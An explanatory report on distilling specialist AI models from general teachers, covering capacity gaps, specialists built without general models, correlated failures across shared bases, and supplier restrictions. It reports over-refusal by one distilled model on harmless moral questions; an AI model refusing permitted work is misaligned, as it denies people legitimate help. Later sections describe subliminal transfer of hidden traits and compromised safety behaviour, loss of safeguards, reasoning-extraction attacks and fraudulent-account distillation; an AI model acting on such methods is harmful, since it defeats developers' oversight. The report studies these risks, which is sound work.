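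*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters and found mixed evidence for the capacity gap. If the gap were the main influence, the smaller teacher should have produced better students at the smallest student sizes, and its advantage should have shrunk or reversed as the students grew. Some tasks showed signs of this pattern, but where the larger teacher was much better at the task, its students were generally better too. On three of the reasoning tests, distillation barely helped, and neither the teacher's strength nor its closeness in size to the student reliably predicted the result.

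The two sets of findings are compatible. If two models label a company's tickets equally well, the company gains nothing from picking the larger one as a teacher, and may do slightly worse if the larger one writes long explanations. If the smaller model mislabels a third of the tickets and the larger one a tenth, the larger one is probably the better teacher, even if the student can't learn everything from it. The cheapest way to find out is to train a student on a small sample of each model's output.

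### Students that match or pass their teachers

Several experiments show that a student can outperform its teacher, so the best available general model does not necessarily limit how good a specialist can be. In some of the Apple runs, students ended up predicting text better than their teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* reports another case on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The teacher, with 8 billion parameters, solved 64.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and a student with only 0.6 billion parameters eventually did better. The result depended on the training method. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's performance collapsed partway through training and never caught up with the teacher's.

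That teacher was partly specialized. The researchers had first given it 105 steps of reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so the student learned from a model that was good at these puzzles but far below frontier ability in general. The result is encouraging for narrow tasks with checkable answers, but few jobs in a company have the exact rules and unlimited supply of examples that logic puzzles do.

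A small student can also outscore a stronger general model that never taught it. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. But on the graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, solved 79.8% of the AIME problems. The larger students came closer to the teacher, with 55.5% at 7 billion parameters, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. For a student as small as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a few billion more parameters might have helped more than a better teacher.

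### A frontier teacher or only a general one

The experiments are fairly good evidence that specialists for difficult language tasks benefit from a general model, because almost every successful student either inherited broad pretraining or learned from a model that had it. They are much weaker evidence that specialists benefit from a frontier teacher in particular. The most direct test would hold a practical business task fixed and vary the teacher's capability up to the frontier, and none of these studies did that.

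The minimum strength of a useful teacher probably depends on the task. Many modest models can supply good enough labels for ticket sorting. In January 2025, few models could write reliable solutions to competition mathematics problems, so a developer who wanted to teach the subject needed one of those few, such as DeepSeek-R1. By May, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.0% on the 2024 AIME, close to DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. A developer who needed only that level of mathematics could then use a teacher small enough to run on a single processor, and the 2026 distillation study used Qwen3-8B as its teacher.

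So a task that needs a frontier teacher when models first learn it may soon need only an ordinary one. The frontier model still matters, because Qwen3-8B itself learned from models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, which had needed large-scale training of their own. But the result suggests that developers may need a frontier model only once for a skill that stays the same. After someone publishes a small model that has the skill, later developers can use it as a teacher.

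DeepSeek concluded from its own comparison that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If so, developers can use modest teachers to spread an existing skill, but they may have to build a new frontier model to get a skill that no current model has.

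## Specialists built without a general model

Some of the best AI systems for predicting protein structures, forecasting weather and playing board games were developed without a general model at any stage. These fields are clear exceptions to Michaud and colleagues' claim that the most competent AI systems in any field today are general ones. In each field, developers had a substitute for a general model, such as a large archive of measurements or a program that could generate and score its own practice problems.

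### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had added to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, by April 2018 (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

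Training one network took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors, which at full rated speed could do about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The finished system used five networks, all trained using an earlier one. If each of the six took 11 days, they needed at most a quarter of the computation assumed earlier for pretraining the base model of a 3-billion-parameter student.

AlphaFold 2 wasn't trained from scratch in the strict sense, because it learned partly from the predictions of an earlier version of itself. The researchers first trained a network on laboratory structures, used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 other protein sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from random weights, drawing 75% of the training examples from these predictions and 25% from the laboratory structures. They also cropped the proteins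 and withheld some of the related sequences that the network uses as input. The new network therefore had to reach the old one's answers from less information, and it was considerably more accurate. The method works because biologists know billions of protein sequences but only about 100,000 unique structures.

No language model contributed to AlphaFold 2, although one idea in its training came from language modelling. Alongside its main task, AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict hidden parts of related protein sequences, much as BERT is trained to predict hidden words. This training used only protein data.

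AlphaFold 3 was also trained partly on predictions from an older model in the same field. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that the new design tended to produce false compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold-Multimer, an older specialist, predicted long, loose loops for those parts, and adding its predictions to the training data greatly reduced the problem.

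AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, and in all but one category it beat strong tools built for that category alone. Its breadth helped, but was limited to molecular biology.

### Weather, games and tables

DeepMind's GenCast forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report in *GenCast* that the model learned from 40 years of weather records and was more skilful than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. One forecast takes about eight minutes on a single processor. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares a newer weather model with GenCast, which it treats as the state of the art, under the conditions of daily forecasting.

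GenCast depends on decades of work by physicists, but not on a general AI model. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining old observations with its own physics simulation. If the simulation is wrong about some remote part of the atmosphere, GenCast may learn the mistake.

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, had no records and started with only the rules of a game. Before each move, a search procedure explored many possible continuations, guided by the network's predictions, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search picked and the eventual winner, so the training data came from the network's own play, aided by search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver,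 Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that training for chess took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's processors generating games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing six. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

TabPFN predicts a missing column in a table of records, such as whether a borrower will repay, from the other columns. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate about 130 million tables from random rules of cause and effect. They then trained a network to fill in values that the program had hidden. Training took about two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. TabPFN makes its predictions for a new table in one pass, with no further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better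 in 2.8 seconds than a combination of older methods tuned for four hours.

TabPFN is a borderline specialist, since the same network can work on medical records and house prices. But it doesn't need language or any knowledge of medicine or houses. Many companies have prediction problems like these, although a large bank's fraud records contain far more than 10,000 rows.

### A tiny network on visual puzzles

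A more surprising case comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 many large language models still did badly on these puzzles.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. The model runs the same two-layer network repeatedly to revise a draft answer and some working notes. It was trained only on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, with 1,000 altered copies of each example in which the grids were rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured. Training took about three days on four H100 processors, which would cost roughly $600 at $2 per GPU hour. The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder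 ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, nearly 100,000 times larger, scored 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%.

Frontier models are now far ahead of the tiny model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, with extra software from a company called Poetiq, had already reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 by late 2025, at $31 per puzzle. The comparison is slightly uneven because the tiny model's scores are for published puzzles, while the foundation ranks frontier models on unpublished ones. That difference can't explain a gap of more than 50 points on ARC-AGI-1.

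Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a released version of the tiny model. It scored 40% when they ran it on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and took the most common answer, but only 29.25% with a single attempt. The model also learns an identifying code for each puzzle during training, and its score fell to zero when the researchers replaced that code with a blank or random one. The model probably can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

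This makes it a narrow tool even among puzzles. One version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 of them, but the same design solved no mazes. Another version solved 85.3% of the mazes but fewer Sudokus than the first. Developers who build specialists this way may have to redesign the network for each task, which those who fine-tune a general model rarely have to do.

An even smaller system, CompressARC, trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card. The score is low by current standards, but it shows that some abstract reasoning needs almost no prior training.

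### What the cases have in common

The five main cases get their examples and their scores in different ways, and none of them uses language.

| System | Source of examples | How developers can tell if an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Laboratory structures, protein sequences and its own predictions | Compare it with the measured structure |
| GenCast | 40 years of reconstructed weather | Compare it with the weather that followed |
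| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Apply the rules of the game |
| TabPFN | Invented tables | Reveal the hidden values |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About a thousand puzzles and their altered copies | Compare it with the correct grid |

The training examples are in the problem's natural form, as coordinates, temperatures, moves or grids. Where real examples are scarce, a simple procedure can make more. Rotating a puzzle gives another valid puzzle, but no equally simple procedure turns one legal dispute into another with a known outcome.

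Building a specialist without a general model is much easier when its output can be scored exactly. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. There is no comparable way to score a reply to an angry customer.

People also supplied knowledge that a general model might otherwise have provided. AlphaFold's designers built facts about physics and geometry into the network. ARC's designers limited the puzzles to ideas small children have, such as objects and counting, so there was little background knowledge to learn.

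Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI in general should follow AlphaFold's example. In their view, spending resources on unrelated tasks leaves fewer for the one that matters, and tasks learned together can interfere with each other. An AI system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is therefore unlikely to outperform a protein specialist at predicting structures. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best at every possible problem.

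The theorem doesn't help their case much, because it averages over all conceivable problems, most of them pure noise, whereas the problems people care about share a lot of structure. A model trained on many such related problems may do better on each, as AlphaFold 3 did within biology. Their point about limited resources is stronger, but it applies mainly to the finished specialist. They want systems that learn new tasks quickly, which they say requires generic knowledge acquired from unlabelled data. A developer who followed their advice could therefore still start with something like a base model, though they doubt that today's language models are the right kind.

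### Driving

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these conditions because they meet some but not others. Examples of driving are plentiful, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a simulator in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so the company can practise rare events without waiting for them.

Only some aspects of driving can be scored exactly. A program can check a planned route for collisions and breaches of traffic law, and Waymo runs a separate system in the car that does so. Whether the braking felt comfortable is a matter of judgment, so Waymo trained another model, the Critic, to assess driving. Tesla also found rules hard to write. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, saying that it was really difficult to put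 human values into code.

Waymo gets most of its small models from *in-domain teachers*, which are large models trained for the same field as the student. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo adapts one large driving model into three teachers, one to drive, one to simulate traffic and one to critique the driving. These teachers are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each into a smaller student. The company says this gives better students for the computation spent, but it publishes no figures.

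Waymo trained one part of its large model using Gemini, Google's general model, and then fine-tuned that part on driving data. If every teacher had learned only from driving, Waymo's distillation would have involved no general model, like AlphaFold's. The part trained using Gemini handles scenes that call for common knowledge, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, or a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but a sensible driver would turn around. This part is too slow to steer the car and is poor at spatial reasoning, so it passes hints to the faster parts.

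For ordinary driving, Michaud and his co-authors still seem right that a car doesn't need broad training on text. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about three years before Google released Gemini. Waymo added the general model later to help with rare situations. How much it helps is unclear, because Waymo gives no comparison between cars with and without it. Waymo and Google also have the same parent company, so Gemini was an easy choice.

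Other developers are moving the same way. Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of a general model from Google. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* offers a 10-billion-parameter driving model as a teacher. The model writes explanations of what is happening on the road, which developers use to train smaller models. Because those explanations are in words, the smaller models probably derive indirectly from a language model, even if their immediate teacher is a driving specialist.

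### Fields where general models took over

Several specialists have added a general model as a component or been replaced by one. DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to prove theorems much as AlphaZero learned chess, by searching for proofs and training on the ones that succeed. A program called Lean checks every step, so the scoring is exact. But people have written far less mathematics in Lean's formal language than in ordinary language. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how DeepMind made up for this shortage by fine-tuning Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal ones.

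In another case, a general model replaced the specialist's network. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game and learned to play it without a language model. In AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini proposes changes to a computer program, a scoring program tests them, and the best versions are changed further. AlphaEvolve found a new method for multiplying small matrices of complex numbers, and it also works on many other problems whose solutions a program can score.

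The change is clearest in programming. DeepMind trained AlphaCode (2022) on public code and then on competition problems, without starting from a general model. It ranked around the middle of the field in online programming contests. AlphaCode 2, which DeepMind fine-tuned from Gemini a year later, outperformed an estimated 85% of entrants. By 2025, as Chollet and colleagues note, AI reasoning systems had achieved a perfect score at the ICPC, the main programming contest for university students.

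Finance has a similar but less clear example. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text, and researchers soon found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests without any special training. In customer support, the word-count ticket classifier shows that training from scratch can still work for sorting. Training a model from scratch to draft replies or contracts is much harder. A law firm's model would first have to learn English, and although the firm may have thousands of old contracts to train it on, it has no program that can tell a good clause from a bad one.

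Chollet and his co-authors say current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if their training data covers the necessary knowledge and the task gives feedback that a program can check. Exact scoring let AlphaZero learn without a general model, but it also let general models improve quickly at mathematics and code, which people have written a great deal about. A specialist built without a general model is probably safest where scoring is exact but text contains little of the necessary knowledge, as with atomic coordinates or air pressure.

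### How much of the economy resembles these cases

These systems prove that developers can build excellent specialists without a general model, but they can't show what share of the economy's tasks would allow it. The best-known successes are a biased sample, because failed attempts rarely lead to famous papers. Three of the five main cases also come from DeepMind, which has more money and expertise than almost any company that wants a specialist.

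The conditions are expensive to create. Laboratories spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank before anyone could train AlphaFold on it. Chollet and his colleagues similarly say that automation with general models requires costly, specialized work to collect knowledge and build programs that check answers.

To estimate the share of tasks suited to specialists built without a general model, someone could take a random sample of the tasks people are paid to do and check whether each has plentiful records, can be scored exactly, and requires little language or common knowledge. Fraud detection and forecasting electricity demand would probably meet all three criteria. Much office work would not, because it consists of reading, writing and dealing with other people.

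## What specialists inherit from a common source

Specialists for reading and writing usually start from one of a few families of general models, and many also learn from a general teacher model. Barnett pointed out that a fault in a base model or teacher could turn up in services throughout the economy. A hundred separate specialist products would then be much less independent than they appear. That weakens the safety case for a portfolio of specialists, which relies partly on independent systems catching one another's mistakes.

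### Ten specialists and one shared fault

Suppose a company runs ten specialists, and each one fails on 5% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k of them fail on the same day is:

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k specialists out of ten.

Now suppose all ten have the same base model, and a fault in it stops all of them on 2% of days. On the other days each fails independently with a probability of 3.06%, so each still fails on 5% of days overall.

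| Specialists failing on the same day | Independent failures | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| At least 2 | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| At least 3 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| At least 5 | 0.006% | 2.0% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 2.0% |

With the shared fault, the company has fewer days with any failures, but at least half the specialists fail together on one day in 50 instead of one in 16,000. Testing the specialists one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 5% failure rate in both cases. The shared fault also makes the specialists worse at checking each other. When one has failed, each of the others has a 42% chance of having failed too, compared with 5% if they were independent.

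The result holds even if the fault doesn't stop every specialist. If the fault gave each one a 50% chance of failing on those days, and other failures rose to keep the total at 5%, at least half of the specialists would still fail together on 1.2% of days.

Splitting specialists evenly between two base models makes it less likely that all of them fail together, but more likely that at least half do. If five specialists use each base, and each base has an independent fault on 2% of days, all ten fail together on only 0.04% of days. But at least five fail on about 4% of days, twice as often as with one base.

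*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with this problem, in which 21 AI agents each build a portfolio by a different method and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents use the same language model, their apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". Conventional programs do the calculations, so the risk is mainly in the stage where the agents judge one another's work. The paper suggests using several language models for that stage.

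### A preference passed on through numbers

A fine-tuned specialist starts with its base model's weights, so it can inherit the base's faults directly. A teacher's faults ought to be easier to keep out, since a developer can read the teacher's examples and delete the bad ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can fail, in an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

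1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask this student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even though it was trained only on numbers. To check that number lists alone don't cause this, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) also trained control students on lists the same model wrote under a neutral instruction. The control students' internal activity barely moved in the direction associated with the animal.

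The strength of the effect varies widely with the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible adapter. They chose the training speed that produced the strongest preference in each case, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. But adapters take little compute to train and are a common way to make specialists, and the effect also grew with the number of different examples.

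Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (LoRA is the usual type of adapter), consider the effect fragile. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the same standard opening instruction as in training. With no opening instruction, it did so in 12.9%, only slightly more than the original model's 8.9%. They also reported that the effect peaks at a medium adapter size, but Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappears if the training speed is tuned separately for each size.

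Blank and colleagues have a plausible explanation for how a student model can learn a teacher's love of cats from lists of numbers. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. If the student is a copy of the same model, learning to pick those numbers produces the same shift, and with it the love of cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, students trained on its numbers learned almost none of the preference. A different model represents cats in a different direction, so the same numbers should affect it much less.

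### How much depends on sharing a base

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more finely with Pythia and OLMo, small research models whose developers have released versions that differ in only one or two respects. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much it rose in those cases.

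| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is then usually tiny. A few runs were exceptions, including one pair with different starting weights and text order, in which the probability rose by 61 points.

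Skills may follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher became better at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

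In a portfolio of specialists, the choice of base and teacher matters more than the number of models. If a developer builds fifty specialists on one base and uses a modified copy of that base as the teacher, a hidden trait could pass from the teacher to all fifty, and reading the training data wouldn't reveal it. This risk is lower when a large model is distilled into a separately trained small one, as with the DeepSeek-R1 students built on Qwen and Llama, because the two have different starting weights. Pruned models that learn from the original network probably don't have this protection, since they keep many of its weights.

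Using a different base model from the teacher's protects a student less when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher's preference, for example for the United Kingdom, passed to students on other bases through answers filtered to remove any mention of the subject. Later work found that the text still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot, so better filtering might prevent the transfer.

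Safety behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a favourite animal. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only on harmless answers took on 25–32% of a compromised teacher's loss of safety in one model family, and up to 61% in another. Rare behaviours seem harder to transmit. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students trained on a teacher's text picked up its broad habits but little of a behaviour that appeared only in response to a special trigger. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities could pick up substantially more of the triggered behaviour.

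### Different companies, similar mistakes

A portfolio built on several unrelated bases would avoid most of this, but the bases might still fail in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway.

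On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement on the second leaderboard by about 7 percentage points, and so did sharing an architecture. But models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so a common ancestor explains only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

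One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Comparing errors this way might reveal some of the relationships between models that model pages leave out.

Random guessing is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would pick them too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' errors to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for the most overlap possible, pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. These numbers are low partly because a mistake that nearly all language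 models make counts as a tempting answer and becomes part of the baseline, even though such a mistake would worry the owner of a portfolio.

The evidence from forecasting is more striking but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so three cautious, independent forecasters would also be wrong in the same direction whenever something surprising happened.

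The clearest practical evidence that models share errors comes from attempts to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment that found a similar problem in programming. Coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same situations.

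Drexler wanted independent systems to criticize one another's proposals, and shared errors make such critics less useful. Kim and his co-authors found that when one model grades another's answers, it tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The bias was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people randomly and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, because 20 careful recruiters would also reject many of the same weak candidates.

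Most of these studies gave every model the same question, but the specialists in a portfolio do different jobs. A misconception about Colombian law shared by their base models won't make a ticket sorter and a contract checker fail together. They might fail together if both misread dates or both follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether specialists can check each other than of how often specialists with different jobs would fail together, which nobody seems to have measured.

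Models could perhaps be more varied with little loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A developer who wanted a second opinion could look for two such models instead of choosing the two with the highest scores.

### Skills without the safeguards

Students can also fail to inherit safeguards their developers would want. General models are usually trained to refuse dangerous requests, and providers often add filters that run outside the model. A student can't copy those filters from the teacher's text. It may not learn to refuse either if it is trained on, for example, well-solved programming problems, which contain few refusals to imitate.

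In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described this as a safety risk. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, an internal OpenAI study found that student models generally gained more skill from a teacher model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. The study measured skill, so OpenAI's claim that safeguards are lost does not come from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, says more cautiously that copying a model's abilities need not copy its safety measures. Both organizations represent companies that lose business when others copy their models.

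Academic work gives some independent support. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that initially safe student models distilled on harmless tasks got better at the tasks but also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed results. In one test, a distilled model leaked private information in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But it refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the other model, and rarely declined to answer questions about events after its training ended.

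How much a specialist needs refusals depends on what it can do. A ticket sorter that can only output a team name has little use for them, but a specialist that writes software can do real damage without them. If they were missing, its developer would have to add safeguards and test them again.

### Correcting a fault at the source

One advantage of a shared base model is that people can look for faults in one place. If a thousand companies build on the same base, a fault that any of them discovers is a warning to all the others, and the base's developer can afford far more testing than a company with one ticket-sorting model. A thousand separately trained models would each have their own faults, and most of the models would get very little scrutiny.

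Tools for finding inherited faults are also improving. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the changes training made to a student model's weights, without seeing the training data. An inspector could in principle run this check on every specialist built on a given base.

In the example of ten specialists, suppose better testing cut the shared fault from 2% of days to 0.2%. Failures of at least half the specialists at once would still be about 30 times as common as if they were independent, but would happen on only one day in 500. Many companies would accept that risk in return for cheaper and better specialists, but it would be much harder to accept for systems that run a power grid.

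Fixing a fault in a general model doesn't repair the specialists that already inherited it. A company that sends each request to the general model gets the correction as soon as the provider updates it, but a company with its own fine-tuned copy has to learn about the fault, obtain the corrected base and train the specialist again. An adapter made for the old base may not work properly with the new one. Many developers also don't record their model's parent, and fewer still record its teachers, so some owners would never find out that the fault could affect their model. A specialist with only a one-time dependence can keep working if the general model disappears, but for the same reason it can keep a fault for years after someone has fixed the original.

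## What happens when access to the teacher is restricted

If specialized models depend on general ones, their developers should suffer when they lose access to a general model, and some should go to trouble and expense to regain it. A rough test came in 2026, when American suppliers tightened control over who may train on their models' outputs. The suppliers accuse Chinese AI companies of collecting millions of outputs anyway, but those companies were mostly building general models to rival the American ones. Developers of ordinary specialized models have largely kept their access, and if they lost it they could turn to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

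### What suppliers restrict

The mildest restriction is contractual. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms limit the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to train a competing system. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described breaching such terms as a contractual violation.

A company that trains a model to sort support tickets using OpenAI's answers isn't competing with OpenAI. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers, and the Frontier Model Forum says suppliers may authorize distillation to adapt models for specialized fields such as the life sciences. It is harder to tell whether a specialized model that writes software competes with the suppliers, because they sell that service themselves.

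Suppliers can also refuse a customer because of where it is or who owns it. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would pull its models from Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company.

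OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning traces, even from paying customers in good standing, and shows only summaries. It tested this protection with automated attackers that tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so a determined outsider might do better.

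Hiding the reasoning may hold a student back less than these precautions suggest. In OpenAI's internal study of programming and defensive cybersecurity, full reasoning had a smaller advantage over summaries after further training. The student given the exact traces then did better only when the students could use the most computation tested, while the one given summaries did better with less computation, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. A developer who can buy only answers and summaries can therefore still teach a student a good deal, at least in these two fields.

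Suppliers can also make their answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to generate reasoning traces that preserves the teacher's accuracy at mathematics but makes students trained on the traces perform significantly worse. In September 2026, three US government agencies advised suppliers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect a customer of malicious distillation. Suppliers could also send such customers to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports.

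These restrictions could affect honest developers by mistake. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts about a narrow subject, and a company that labels twenty thousand old support tickets in one night would match that pattern. Anthropic also looks for prompts that would be useful for training a rival general model. Support tickets are of little use for that, so most companies would probably escape suspicion. A company that was wrongly suspected might never learn why its labels had become worse, so having staff check a sample would be sensible.

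### The scale of the campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and work as an agent |
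| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent and use of other programs |

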